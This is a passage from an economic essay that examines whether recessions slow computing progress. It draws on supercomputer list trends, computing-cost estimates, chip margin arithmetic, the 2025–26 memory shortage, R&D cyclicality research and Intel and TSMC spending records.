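At the launch of the June 2019 list, covered by The Next Platform, Strohmaier explained why the bottom of the list slowed first. Commercial buyers watch price-performance closely, and when new machines offered less improvement than they expected, they bought smaller ones or none. Public laboratories had fairly stable yearly budgets, so they could save for an extra year or two and then buy a larger machine. That kept the top of the list growing until 2013, when the laboratories could no longer lengthen the time between purchases.

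This account is hard to reconcile with the figures that Strohmaier and his colleagues published in 2015. If the end of Dennard scaling had made new processors disappointing, speed per processor should have grown more slowly after 2008. Its growth didn't slow, because the added cores made up for the stalled speed of each core.

The explanation could still hold if Linpack overstates how much companies gained from new processors. Doubling a processor's frequency reliably doubles a program's speed, but doubling the number of cores helps only if the program can divide up its work, which Linpack does well. A company running older software may have gained much less from a new processor than the Linpack score suggested, and so had less reason to buy a big machine. That seems plausible, but the TOP500 data can't test it because every score comes from Linpack.

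Electricity may matter more. Feldman pointed out that once a machine needs more power than its building can supply, the owner has to build a larger facility, wait for more efficient hardware or rent computing elsewhere. The highest power draw of any supercomputer rose about ninefold between 2007 and 2017. Before 2008, the number of processors per machine was growing at a rate of 13-fold per decade, and floor space, wiring and electricity bills tend to grow with it. Buyers would probably have reached a limit eventually even without a recession, but the recession may have made some of them reach it sooner.

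#### Changes in who is on the list

The TOP500 covers only machines whose owners choose to report them. In 2015 The Next Platform cited estimates that 15% to 20% of high-performance computing sites ran the list's benchmark. Some very large machines are also missing. The Next Platform (2025) names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among those that boycott the list.

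Missing machines could explain the new trend only if the share of owners who stayed off the list kept rising. If that share were constant, the 500th machine would be slower, but its speed would still grow at the same rate. Feldman doubted in 2016 that owners had become less keen to report their machines, and some had clearly become keener. Chinese internet companies and anonymous firms were submitting ordinary business clusters that probably did little scientific computing. China went from 37 listed machines in mid-2015 to 167 a year later, yet turnover across the whole list remained slow.

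The explanation is much stronger for recent years. The November 2026 list had only 27 new machines, by far the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). This happened during a boom, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links it to AI data centres taking the new hardware. Low turnover on the list is therefore weak evidence of a downturn, because record demand for computers elsewhere can also cause it.

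The recession and austerity probably caused some of the slowdown between 2008 and the early 2010s. They explain what followed poorly, and the rising cost of adding processors and, more recently, the move to AI data centres fit it better. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, and Feldman still wrote in 2017 that there was no definitive cause.

### The cost of computing

Price-performance could have worsened even though processors kept getting faster. To extend Nordhaus's record of computing costs from 2007 to 2022, Coyle and Hampton linked three generations of SPEC tests using machines that appeared in more than one. They then matched each processor to prices from hardware websites, adjusted for inflation.

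They also looked at graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed for video and games but suit any calculation that splits into many small parts, including those used in AI. The table converts the paper's logarithmic rates into ordinary percentages. The figures for central processors, the main processors in ordinary computers, are averages of four SPEC measures.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost, central processors | Yearly fall in cost, GPUs |
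|---|---|---|
| 2000–05 | 36% | no data |
| 2005–15 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) |
| 2015–22 | 3% | 17% |

Coyle and Hampton estimate that the cost of central processors fell much more slowly after 2005. Yet they conclude that the fall in computing costs slowed only from the mid-2010s, which would mean that the recession did no lasting harm. The mid-2010s date fits throughput better than cost.

Coyle and Hampton have also given different dates for the slowdown. The published version of their study, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), reports that the decline slowed from 2010. *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* (Hampton, 2023), a summary for general readers, describes a slight slowdown around 2010 and a clearer one from 2015. It notes that the 2015 slowdown does not coincide with the economy-wide productivity slowdown of 2008.

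The regression allows the trend to change only in 2005 and 2015, so it could not have detected a break in 2008. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had ended shortly before, and 2015 to divide the period roughly evenly. A sharp slowdown during the recession would only have lowered the average for the whole decade.

Another set of estimates puts the slowdown closer to the recession. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years. At the pace of the most recent six to eight years, the same growth would have taken 10 to 16 years. Counting back six to eight years from March 2015 puts the start of the slower trend between 2007 and 2009.

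This is the best evidence that the recession slowed improvement in price-performance, and it agrees fairly well with Coyle and Hampton. Tenfold growth every 10 to 16 years means costs fall by 13% to 21% a year, a range that includes their 19% for central processors. But the end of Dennard scaling could just as easily have caused a slowdown that began somewhere between 2005 and 2009. The slowdown also lasted too long for a recession to be a natural explanation. AI Impacts found in *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) that the slow trend was still in place, with no particular sign of further slowing between 2011 and 2017.

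The size of the later slowdown depends on which chips people buy. Progress nearly stopped for buyers who stayed with central processors, but not for those who could switch to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no figures for how much computing took place on GPUs, so they assumed a share of 1% in 2006 and tried several growth rates. If the share grew by 10% a year, the combined cost of computing fell by only 4% a year after 2015. If it grew by 30% a year, the cost fell by 17% a year, almost as fast as in the previous decade.

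The cost of computing still fell far more slowly than Staniford's results would suggest. The best servers were getting 73% to 85% faster each year, but Coyle and Hampton's figures imply that computing per dollar rose by less than 30% a year between 2005 and 2015, even on SPEC's throughput tests. Manufacturers may have been charging more for their fastest processors. The difference could also come from comparing the best servers of four years with a broad sample of processors over ten.

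## Why do chip prices not track chip technology in slumps and booms?

The price of a chip is the cost of making it plus the manufacturer's margin. Better technology lowers the cost, but the margin shrinks when manufacturers have more chips than they can sell and grows when chips are scarce. Price-performance can therefore improve faster than the technology in a slump, and can get worse in a boom even while the technology improves.

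The gross margin is the share of the price left over after production costs, so:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Suppose a memory chip costs $50 to make and sells for $100, a gross margin of 50%. A year later, better technology has cut the cost of making the chip by 21%, to $39.50. The new price depends on the margin, even though the technology has improved by the same amount in each case. The price falls to $79 if the margin is unchanged, falls to about $49 if a glut has pushed the margin down to 20%, and rises to about $198 if a shortage has pushed the margin up to 80%.

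Margins on chips swing this widely partly because supply adjusts slowly. According to Fortune (2026), the cleanrooms for a new memory factory take years to build, so manufacturers can't quickly relieve a shortage. Supply is also slow to fall in a glut, because manufacturers have already paid for their factories and usually prefer to keep them running.

### The cost of making a component

The economist Kenneth Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, worked out how fast chip prices should fall if they followed production costs. A fab makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts them apart. For advanced chips, processing the wafer accounts for most of the cost, which gives:

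cost per component = (processing cost per area of good silicon × area per chip) ÷ components per chip

"Good" silicon is the area left after the fab discards defective chips. Moore's law concerns only the last term and does not determine cost by itself. If a chip had four times as many components but was also four times as large, each component would cost the same as before.

Until the mid-1990s, a new generation of manufacturing technology arrived about every three years and made the smallest features on a chip 30% narrower. Each component therefore took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). A new memory chip held four times as many components as the last, so it needed about twice the area.

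The processing cost per area of good silicon stayed roughly constant, because larger wafers and a growing share of working chips offset the rising cost of processing each wafer. The cost per component therefore changed by a factor of 1 × 2 ÷ 4, or one half, every three years, a fall of 21% a year.

Actual memory prices fell by about 30% a year on average between 1974 and 1995. Flamm attributes most of the difference to clever design. Engineers built memory cells in three dimensions and added layers of wiring. This packed components more tightly, so each new chip was only about 1.4 times as large as the last instead of twice. Replacing 2 with 1.4 in the calculation gives a cost decline of 30% a year. Flamm took the 1.4 from the same type of memory chip, so the match is not a fully independent test, although his price data did not use chip sizes.

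### Memory prices from 1975 to 1998

Over shorter periods, the measured fall in the price of DRAM, the working memory of computers, no longer matches the fall in cost calculated from Flamm's formula, as the table shows. The second and third periods in the table overlap.

| Period | Yearly fall in DRAM price | Yearly fall in cost from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–85 | 40% | 30% |
| 1985–94 | 20% | 30% |
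| 1991–95 | 12% | 30% |
| 1995–98 | 64% | 41% |

The formula gives a faster decline in the last period because the industry switched to two-year manufacturing generations. On a logarithmic scale, the switch explains only about a fifth of the acceleration from 12% to 64%. Flamm also tried the very optimistic assumption that engineers had stopped chips from growing at all. Costs would then have fallen by 50% a year, which still explains less than two-fifths of the acceleration.

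Most of the swing must therefore have come from the market. Flamm describes the decade after 1985 as exceptional, with international trade disputes over chips and, near the end, a sudden surge in demand for personal computers. His possible explanations for the late 1990s include swings in demand, tougher competition and shorter product lives. By 1994, prices were about three times as high as they would have been if they had fallen by 30% a year since 1985. Over the three years after 1995, they fell to less than a quarter of the level that the formula's 41% annual decline would have produced. Much of the crash may have just undone the earlier run-up.

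Recessions had little to do with the changes in how fast chip prices fell. The slowest and fastest declines in the table both occurred during the same US economic expansion, which lasted from the spring of 1991 to the spring of 2001.

Market conditions do not explain every gap, though. Flamm suspects that manufacturing costs fell unusually fast before 1985, when Japanese companies were entering the market with better production methods, developed partly in government-backed research projects. The cost data for those years are too poor to test this. Technology also partly explains why Intel's microprocessor prices fell by 47% a year between 1993 and 1995 while DRAM prices fell slowly in the same economy. Intel was catching up with the memory makers by adopting a new manufacturing generation every two years.

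In 2004, Flamm concluded that chip prices could not keep falling by more than 60% a year and that the decline would probably settle at a little over 40% a year, but it slowed to well below that rate.

### The slowdown after 2000

Economists measure chip prices with quality-adjusted price indexes, which try to separate price changes from changes in quality. The simplest kind, a matched-model index, follows the price of each model from one period to the next and averages the changes. It can miss progress that arrives with new models. If a $300 processor stays at $300 while the manufacturer launches one twice as fast at the same price, buyers can get twice the performance per dollar, but the matched-model index doesn't change. A hedonic index avoids this by estimating how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as speed or memory, and then calculating how the price of a fixed set of characteristics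 changes.

Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, used both methods. By his estimate, the technology alone should have lowered costs by 20% to 30% a year for as long as Moore's law continued, and a competitive industry should have passed these savings on to buyers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for microprocessors fell by almost 50% a year in the early 2000s and by 38% a year from 2005 to late 2007. The decline then slowed to 11% a year until late 2011 and to 3% a year after that. The bureau stopped publishing the index in 2015.

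Processor prices fell less than a third as fast in the four years after the Great Recession began as in the three years before, which looks like the clearest sign of a recession damaging computing. But Flamm's own hedonic index, built from Intel's price lists, shows the slowdown starting later. The index fell by 37% a year from January 2006 to January 2009, which includes the first year of the recession, then by 14% a year until November 2010 and by about 3% a year until 2014.

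#### The dispute over Intel's prices

The recession may not have slowed the fall in chip prices at all. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argue that Intel's list prices became misleading around 2006, when the company began to keep a chip's list price fairly stable throughout its life while giving some customers private discounts that grew as the chip aged. An index based on list prices would then miss most of the fall. They therefore used only recently launched models, on which they expected discounts to be small, and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year in both 2000–08 and 2008–12.

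Nobody outside Intel and its large customers can check those discounts, so Flamm tested the idea by comparing list prices with what internet retailers charged for 163 desktop processors between 2000 and 2010. If hidden discounts on older chips had grown after 2006, one would expect retail prices to start falling further below list prices as a chip aged. But after allowing for list price, retail prices fell by about 0.6% for each month of a chip's age both before and after 2006.

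This counts against the hidden-discount theory but doesn't rule it out, because a computer manufacturer buying millions of chips may get discounts that retail buyers don't. Flamm also objects that Byrne and his colleagues measured performance almost entirely by benchmark scores, and he argues that this choice accounts for their result. They therefore disagree about what counts as quality as well as what buyers paid.

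If the slowdown is real, higher margins probably caused some of it. Flamm notes that Intel began pushing to raise its margins in about 2010, partly by raising average selling prices, and that its main rival, AMD, had become a much weaker threat. A quality-adjusted price index accounts for improvements in the chips, but it still includes price increases that come from higher margins.

Production costs could show whether Intel's technology slowed around the time of the recession, but the company has published two conflicting sets of figures. In 2012, it showed investors that the cost per transistor had fallen by roughly 30% a year until 2007 and by about 18% a year afterwards. In 2015, it showed costs falling by only 12% to 18% a year over the same period, with no slowdown after 2007. Flamm thinks the company had probably changed how it measured the area of a transistor.

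#### Other kinds of chip

The decline in memory prices slowed later than the decline in processor prices. South Korea's export prices for DRAM fell by 38% a year between early 2005 and late 2011, then rose by 2% a year over the next five years. Flamm reads this as a sign that manufacturing progress had slowed, and memory makers were telling investors the same. But by 2011 three companies made 80% to 90% of the world's DRAM, so weaker competition could also have kept prices up.

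A slump does not make every price fall faster, either. Many companies design chips and pay a contract manufacturer to make them. Flamm cites a quality-adjusted index of what these manufacturers charged for processed wafers, which fell by 12% in 2008 and only 8.5% in 2009. If the recession reduced their margins in 2009, something else outweighed the effect on prices.

### Prices since 2020

The recession of early 2020 did not produce a glut of memory, because people working from home needed laptops and online services, both of which use a lot of chips. Lee reports in *SK Hynix, 3Q Operating Profit 1.2997 Trillion KRW... Up 175% YoY* that SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, earned 175% more operating profit in the third quarter of 2020 than a year earlier, on sales that were only 19% higher. Its operating margin, which also subtracts research and other running costs, rose from about 7% to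 16%. Gong reports in *SK Hynix Reports Q3 Operating Profit of 4.1718 Trillion KRW* that its profit was up another 220% a year later, during a worldwide chip shortage. Profits are an indirect guide to prices, because a company can also earn more by selling more chips or making them more cheaply. Still, if every recession squeezed margins, one would expect these profits to have fallen.

Memory prices dropped steeply in 2022–23 as demand for electronics fell, even though the United States was not in recession. SK hynix and its American rival Micron both made heavy losses. Memory per dollar rose rapidly, but part of the gain came from companies selling at a loss.

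#### The memory shortage of 2025–26

Prices then rose much further than they had fallen. In October 2025, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), by the market researcher TrendForce, attributed rising server memory prices to the expansion of data centres. It forecast that the contract prices large buyers pay for ordinary DRAM would rise by 18% to 23% that quarter. A month later, TrendForce expected a rise of 45% to 50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) forecast a further rise of 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. Together, the last two forecasts imply that prices would nearly triple in six months.

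Estimates for the rest of 2026 differ widely. In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast that prices would rise 13% to 18% in the third quarter, and noted that buyers of PCs and smartphones were reaching the limit of what they could afford. In October, 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a Chinese news report, put the third-quarter rise at about 40%, following a rise of about 80% in the second quarter.

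Micron's accounts show that little of this came from higher production costs. Its revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the summer quarter of 2025 to $54.2 billion a year later, while its adjusted gross margin rose from 45.7% to 87.0%, according to a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026). Those figures imply that its production costs rose only from about $6.1 billion to $7.0 billion, so nearly all of the additional $43 billion in revenue was gross profit. If the cost of making each chip had stayed the same, the change in margin would mean that prices rose to about 4.2 times their earlier level.

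SK hynix had a similar year. Its operating margin was already 47% in the third quarter of 2025, a record quarter for profit (The Korea Times, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*, 2025). A year later it was 80% (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). Memory prices had risen to levels last seen years earlier, but the best memory on sale was still improving. The company was moving production to a newer DRAM process and expected its latest type of memory for AI processors to outsell the previous one by the end of the year.

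Expensive memory can also reduce how much other hardware people buy. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68% of* (2026) forecast that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would grow by 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. Spending on everything else would fall by about 9%, even during an investment boom. TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts for the memory market, so the effect may be smaller.

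The shortage may end at different times for different products. SK hynix expects memory to stay scarce through 2030, though it benefits if customers believe this. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027, but by no more than 5% a quarter in the second half, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). It expects a glut of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, and falling flash prices from the spring, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). Samsung and SK hynix make both, so if the forecast is right, they will be selling DRAM in a shortage and flash in a glut at the same time, even without a recession.

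### Looking for a recession in a price series

A modest change in margins can look like a year of lost progress, which is a factor of 1.41 at a two-year doubling time. A rise in Micron's gross margin from 45.7% to about 62% would have raised its prices by that factor with no change in technology or costs, and its margin actually rose far more.

During a slump, thin margins make price-performance look better and can hide a real slowdown in the technology. One or two years later, margins recover and price-performance looks worse. Buyers would first notice the absence of any chips that manufacturers cancelled during the slump at about the same time, so a price series alone can't distinguish the effect of recovering margins from the effect of cancelled chips.

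This weakens some of the evidence on the Great Recession. AI Impacts' estimate that price-performance improved more slowly starting sometime between 2007 and 2009 is based on prices, and Intel was raising its margins from about 2010. Margins can't distort Staniford's server results, which measure only speed.

Prices are a better guide to chip technology over long periods, because margins can't keep rising or falling forever. Flamm's formula roughly matched memory prices over two decades but was badly wrong for most of the shorter periods within them. To detect damage from a single recession, researchers would need to compare years with similar margins, or measure production costs and performance directly.

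## Do chipmakers cut research and factory building in a downturn?

Chipmakers publish their annual spending on research and factories, which is more direct evidence of a recession's damage than prices are. A recession would slow technical progress mainly by reducing research and development (R&D), because a company that stops developing its next chip will have nothing better to sell a few years later. Factory spending mostly determines how many of the new chips the company can make. Intel kept its research budget almost level through the slumps of 2001 and 2008–09, while factory spending at Intel and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC varied much more.

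### Should research rise or fall in a recession?

Economists have a good argument that research should rise in a downturn. Engineers who work on a future product are not helping to make or sell the current one. The company loses a lot of output this way when orders are plentiful, but very little in a slump. The argument, often associated with Joseph Schumpeter, applies to anything that improves a business but interferes with production, such as retraining staff or refitting a factory.

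The opposing argument is that research is harder to fund in a recession, when profits shrink and credit becomes scarce. A company has to pay its researchers now for products that might earn something years later, so it might have to suspend projects even if it wants to do more research.

*Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?* (Barlevy, 2005) examines American private industry's inflation-adjusted R&D spending and the number of scientists and engineers it employed from 1954 to 2002. Growth in at least one of these measures fell in almost every recession year. The exception was the early 1980s, when R&D kept growing at its earlier rate.

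Barlevy then tested whether R&D growth slows in recessions because companies are short of money. The test used publicly traded companies with at least $50 million in cash or a net worth of at least $150 million. These companies could have paid for more R&D during a slump, but their average R&D growth still fell in every recession, including those of the early 1980s. Such companies matter most for total R&D, since companies with at least 5,000 employees did 81% of the R&D that private industry paid for between 1957 and 1998.

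Barlevy (2004), in *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models*, attributes cuts in research during downturns to competition between inventors. In the model, people either make goods or do research, and each discovery gives rivals a starting point for the next one. An inventor earns profits only until somebody improves on the invention, so the first few years matter most.

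Suppose a research project costs $100 million in normal times but only $80 million in a two-year recession, when the engineers have little else to do. The product earns $100 million a year in normal times and $50 million a year in the recession. If it sells for ten years, each dollar of research brings in $10 in normal times and $11.25 in the recession, so the company should do the research in the recession. If a rival replaces the product after two years, each dollar brings in $2 in normal times and $1.25 in the recession, so the company should wait.

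This effect makes research fall in recessions only if profits swing widely. In the simplest version of Barlevy's model, profits don't swing enough, and research still rises in recessions. Adding fixed costs, which a company pays however little it sells, makes profits swing more, and research then falls.

Chipmakers have very high fixed costs and their products go out of date quickly, so the theory suggests they should cut research more than most companies. But in the model a discovery starts earning money immediately, whereas a new chip takes years to develop. A chipmaker that starts a project in a recession will probably sell the result during the recovery, so it has much less reason to delay the project until the economy improves.

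Evidence from France suggests a larger role for credit. *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) covers 13,000 companies from 1994 to 2004. Companies with good access to credit did more research in slumps, consistent with the Schumpeterian argument, while those with poor access cut their research spending steeply. The pattern appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as security.

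The two results conflict, because Barlevy found that even well-funded companies cut back. The conflict may come partly from the way each study classified companies as short of credit. A company with $50 million in cash can still be short of money if its next project costs $500 million. Van Giersbergen, van Garderen and Bun (2018) also doubt part of the analysis in Barlevy's later article, *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), so the role of credit remains unsettled.

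Crouzet and Eberly (2026) report that American investment in buildings and equipment rises and falls sharply with the economy, while R&D does so only mildly. They suggest uncertainty can explain the difference. A company unsure about future demand has good reason to delay building a factory, because it can't easily get its money back if customers don't appear. Research is a cheaper way to preserve future choices, which are worth more when the future is harder to predict.

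### Intel's budgets

The table gives Intel's sales and spending in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The figures come from Intel's *Form 10-K* for 2003 and *Form 10-K* (2011), except for the last row, which comes from its annual report for 2011.

| Year | Sales | Research | Factories and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33.7 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 2001 | 26.5 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 2002 | 26.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
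| 2003 | 30.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 2007 | 38.3 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 2008 | 37.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 2009 | 35.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 2010 | 43.6 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 2011 | 54.0 | 8.4 | 10.8 |

In 2001, Intel's sales fell by 21% and its net income by 88%, but it cut research spending by less than 3%. A year later, research spending was higher than before the slump. Intel cut research spending even less in the Great Recession. In 2009, it was 2% lower than in 2007, while sales were 8% lower.

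Intel's research spending grew by an average of 23% a year between 1994 and 2000, but that growth stopped abruptly in 2001. This would count as a steep fall in Barlevy's data, which track growth, even though Intel spent almost as much on research as before.

Progress in chips also seems to need more research every year. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that research effort grew roughly eightfold between 1995 and 2015, or 11% a year. If the industry needed all of that growth to maintain its rate of progress, two years of flat research effort would leave it 19% short. In Kurzweil's model, a shortfall of that size delays hardware by about ten weeks for each year it lasts. Intel's research spending had already slipped from $5.9 billion in 2006, so the recession was not the only reason for its flat budget.

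Intel's factory spending, by contrast, rose by 10% in 2001 and then halved by 2003. It probably rose because Intel had ordered much of the equipment before sales collapsed. Spending had been exceptionally high in 2000 and 2001, and the $3.7 billion that Intel spent in 2003 was close to its average for 1996–99.

Intel introduced new technology despite the cuts. When it announced its results for 2003, it credited several years of investment for its record shipments of processors, though its executives had an interest in defending that spending. Intel also had new factories that made smaller transistors on larger wafers, and it planned to use them to reduce costs in 2004.

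#### The 2009 commitment

In February 2009, near the bottom of the Great Recession, Intel said it would spend $7 billion over two years on American factories. According to Intel's *2-Year Plan to Focus on Leading-Edge Technologies* (2009), this was its largest investment in a new manufacturing process. Intel would use the money to equip existing sites in Oregon, Arizona and New Mexico to make chips with 32-nanometre technology, the generation after the one it was then selling.

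Intel planned to invest $7 billion in the U.S. in 2009 as the recession deepened. Its latest quarterly profit had fallen by 90% from a year earlier, and it had just announced that it would close older factories and cut as many as 6,000 jobs, according to E-Commerce Times. Benton's *Intel to invest $7 billion in U.S. as recession deepens* (2009) reports that the plan did not surprise analysts, who considered it in line with Intel's normal capital spending.

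Intel's accounts support the analysts. The company spent $9.7 billion on factories and equipment worldwide in 2009 and 2010 combined, down from $10.2 billion in the previous two years. With its commitment, Intel therefore protected its newest technology within a slightly smaller budget and made the cuts at its older factories.

Much of the research was already complete, and Intel demonstrated a working 32-nanometre processor on the day of the announcement. Cancelling the factories would have saved the cost of the equipment but wasted years of development. Intel also brought production forward into 2009 instead of holding the new chips until the recovery, as some economic theories suggest a company should. According to Intel, the technology was in PCs and servers by 2010. The company had a record year in 2010 and doubled its factory spending in 2011.

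### TSMC's factories

The table gives figures for TSMC, a contract manufacturer, in billions of New Taiwan dollars. They come from its *Form 20-F* for 2003 and its *20F 2009*. TSMC changed how it calculated the last column during this period, so small differences in that column mean little.

| Year | Sales | Factories and equipment | Share of capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 166 | 104 | 106% |
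| 2001 | 126 | 70 | 51% |
| 2002 | 162 | 55 | 73% |
| 2003 | 203 | 38 | 89% |
| 2007 | 323 | 84 | 93% |
| 2008 | 333 | 59 | 88% |
| 2009 | 296 | 88 | 75% |

In 2001, TSMC's sales fell by 24% and almost half of its capacity stood idle. It cut factory spending by a third that year and kept cutting until 2003, when spending was 64% below its peak. By then sales had reached a new record, and TSMC's operations were bringing in three times as much cash as it was spending on factories, so a shortage of money can't explain the last of those cuts. TSMC had added a lot of capacity during the boom and needed time to use it.

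TSMC behaved very differently in the next slump. It cut factory spending by 30% in 2008, while sales were still growing slightly, then raised it by 48% in 2009, when sales fell by 11% and a quarter of its capacity was idle. Spending more than doubled in 2010, to $5.94 billion, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2010 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of an earnings call. Despite the 2008 cut, TSMC still added modern capacity. At the end of 2009, its factories for 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size, could process 31% more wafers a month than two years earlier.

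Research probably held up better than factory building in 2001. TSMC's operating expenses, which include research, selling and administration, rose by 21% that year and were flat in 2009. Research could still have been cut in either year, but a large cut would probably have shown in these totals. For 2011, TSMC planned to increase research spending by nearly 39% to stay ahead of Samsung and GlobalFoundries, according to New Electronics' *TSMC reports 2010 sales of $406billion*.

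Companies also postpone factories outside recessions. In 2011, Intel announced Fab 42, an Arizona factory that would cost more than $5 billion and open in 2013. Intel halted the project in January 2014, well into an economic expansion, according to Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law*.

### Companies that ran out of money

Intel and TSMC were among the strongest companies in the industry, so their accounts make the industry look healthier than it was. The German memory maker Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009, after a long glut of memory chips. Its larger rivals survived and kept developing new memory. One company's failure does not delay advances in the best chips for long unless that company was well ahead of the others, but it leaves fewer companies to get through the next slump.

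AMD could no longer afford to build factories on its own and needed a wealthy outside investor to take them over. In 2009 it was handing them to a new Abu Dhabi-backed company that planned a $4.6 billion factory in Malta, New York, according to BetaNews' *While AMD banks on Abu Dhabi, Intel waves a $7 billion US flag*. New York State reportedly contributed about $1 billion. AMD kept designing processors, and its best servers soon caught up with Intel's.

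### Why the leaders kept spending

A chipmaker that pauses investment alone can lose customers to rivals that continue. Chipmakers might all save money by pausing together, but each has a reason to continue if it expects the others to. In its report for 2009, TSMC warned that it could become less competitive if it fell behind in technology, and that some rivals might receive government bailouts. It also warned that factories it shut in a slump might not restart in time for the recovery, and that new equipment could take six months or more to arrive. Companies routinely list such risks for investors, so the warnings alone are weak evidence, but TSMC's spending in 2009 is consistent with them.

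Long development times also protect research from cuts. Intel aimed to introduce a new processor design about every two years and a new manufacturing process in the years between, so it always had several projects under way. A nearly finished project is harder to cut than one that has barely begun, because cancelling it saves only the last part of its cost but gives up all the sales it would have brought.

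For many years the industry also had a shared schedule. A new generation of chips needs better machines for printing patterns on silicon, and compatible new ways to deposit, etch and polish materials. Different companies supply the tools for these steps, and an advance in one is of little use until the others are ready. Flamm says the printing equipment usually sets the pace.

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors set out what each part of the industry would need to achieve and when. Soft Machines calls Moore's law a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies started research many years ahead to meet the roadmap's dates. A supplier that cut research in a recession risked missing a generation of chips that its competitors would be ready for.

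But the roadmap could not force anyone to spend money. If every chipmaker had delayed its next factory, suppliers could have slowed down without losing business to each other. The last edition of the roadmap appeared in 2015. Soft Machines attributes its end largely to advanced manufacturing becoming concentrated in a few companies.

### Rising costs and fewer companies

A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*. In 2017 the head of GlobalFoundries estimated that a 7-nanometre fab would cost $10 billion to $12 billion and a 5-nanometre fab $14 billion to $18 billion. Even Jurvetson called the rising cost a problem in 2004, when he thought it was doubling every three years. The 1998 and 2010 figures imply a doubling time closer to seven years, though the comparison is rough because fabs differ in size.

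As fabs become more expensive, companies have fewer ways to make a small cut. Intel's 2001 factory budget would have paid for more than three fabs at the 2001 price of about $2 billion each, while its 2010 budget would have paid for one at the 2010 price. A company building three fabs can delay one and still introduce its new technology in the others. If the next fab takes a whole year's budget, the choice is closer to all or nothing, although the company can refit an existing building instead, as Intel did in 2009.

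The cost has driven most companies out of advanced manufacturing. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a count of 20 manufacturers at the 130-nanometre generation, new in 2001, and five at 22 and 20 nanometres about a decade later. Soft Machines later listed four at the leading edge: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries stopped developing more advanced processes in 2018, during an economic expansion.

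### What would make the leaders stop?

The leading chipmakers would not run out of money in a recession like that of 2008–09. In 2009, Intel's operations brought in $11.2 billion in cash after paying for research, and it spent $4.5 billion of that on factories and equipment. The cash coming in could have fallen by another 60% before Intel needed savings or loans to cover that spending. At the end of 2010, it also held $21.5 billion in cash and investments.

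TSMC had less cash to spare in 2001. Its operations brought in NT$76 billion in cash, and it spent NT$70 billion on factories even after cutting that spending by a third. Spending at the 2000 level would have exceeded its operating cash by NT$28 billion. In 2009 it used only 55% of its operating cash on factories, despite its large increase in spending.

Weak demand could stop the leading chipmakers from investing sooner than a lack of cash would. TSMC had plenty of money in 2003 but still cut back because it already had enough capacity. If chipmakers expected customers to make do with existing chips for many years, they might postpone the next generation however much cash they had. They would all have to decide this at about the same time, because any that continued could take the others' customers. Demand would have to collapse for much longer than it did in 2001 or 2009, in something closer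 to the breakdown that Mody describes.

A joint pause is more likely when there are fewer companies. Suppose each company independently has a one-in-four chance of pausing in a severe slump. The chance that they all pause is about one in a trillion with twenty companies, one in 1,024 with five, and one in 64 with three. Companies that share customers and lenders don't decide independently, so the risk in 2001 was higher than one in a trillion, but the industry had more companies then that could continue if others stopped. If one company is well ahead, the frontier can stall when that company alone pauses.

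Concentration also has advantages in a recession. The remaining companies are larger and can spread the cost of research over more sales. By Barlevy's reasoning, they should also be less short-sighted, because a company with fewer rivals can expect to profit from a discovery for longer. Governments may be more willing to rescue a company when hardly any others can do its work.

The industry is therefore probably safer in an ordinary recession than it was in 2001, when it had many more companies but some had little spare cash. But it is probably more exposed to a deep and lasting fall in demand, especially for a product that several leading companies now depend on, such as AI chips.

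## Does progress depend on time or on how much is produced?

Intel and TSMC kept developing new chips through past slumps, but their sales fell, and this may itself slow progress. Jurvetson's view is roughly that computing becomes cheaper simply as time passes, so a year of weak sales changes little. But if it becomes cheaper because manufacturers learn from making chips, a fall in production slows progress even if research budgets aren't cut.

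The idea of learning from production goes back to 1936, when Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aircraft fell by about 20% each time a plant's cumulative production doubled. Researchers have since found similar cost declines for dozens of products, from beer to memory chips.

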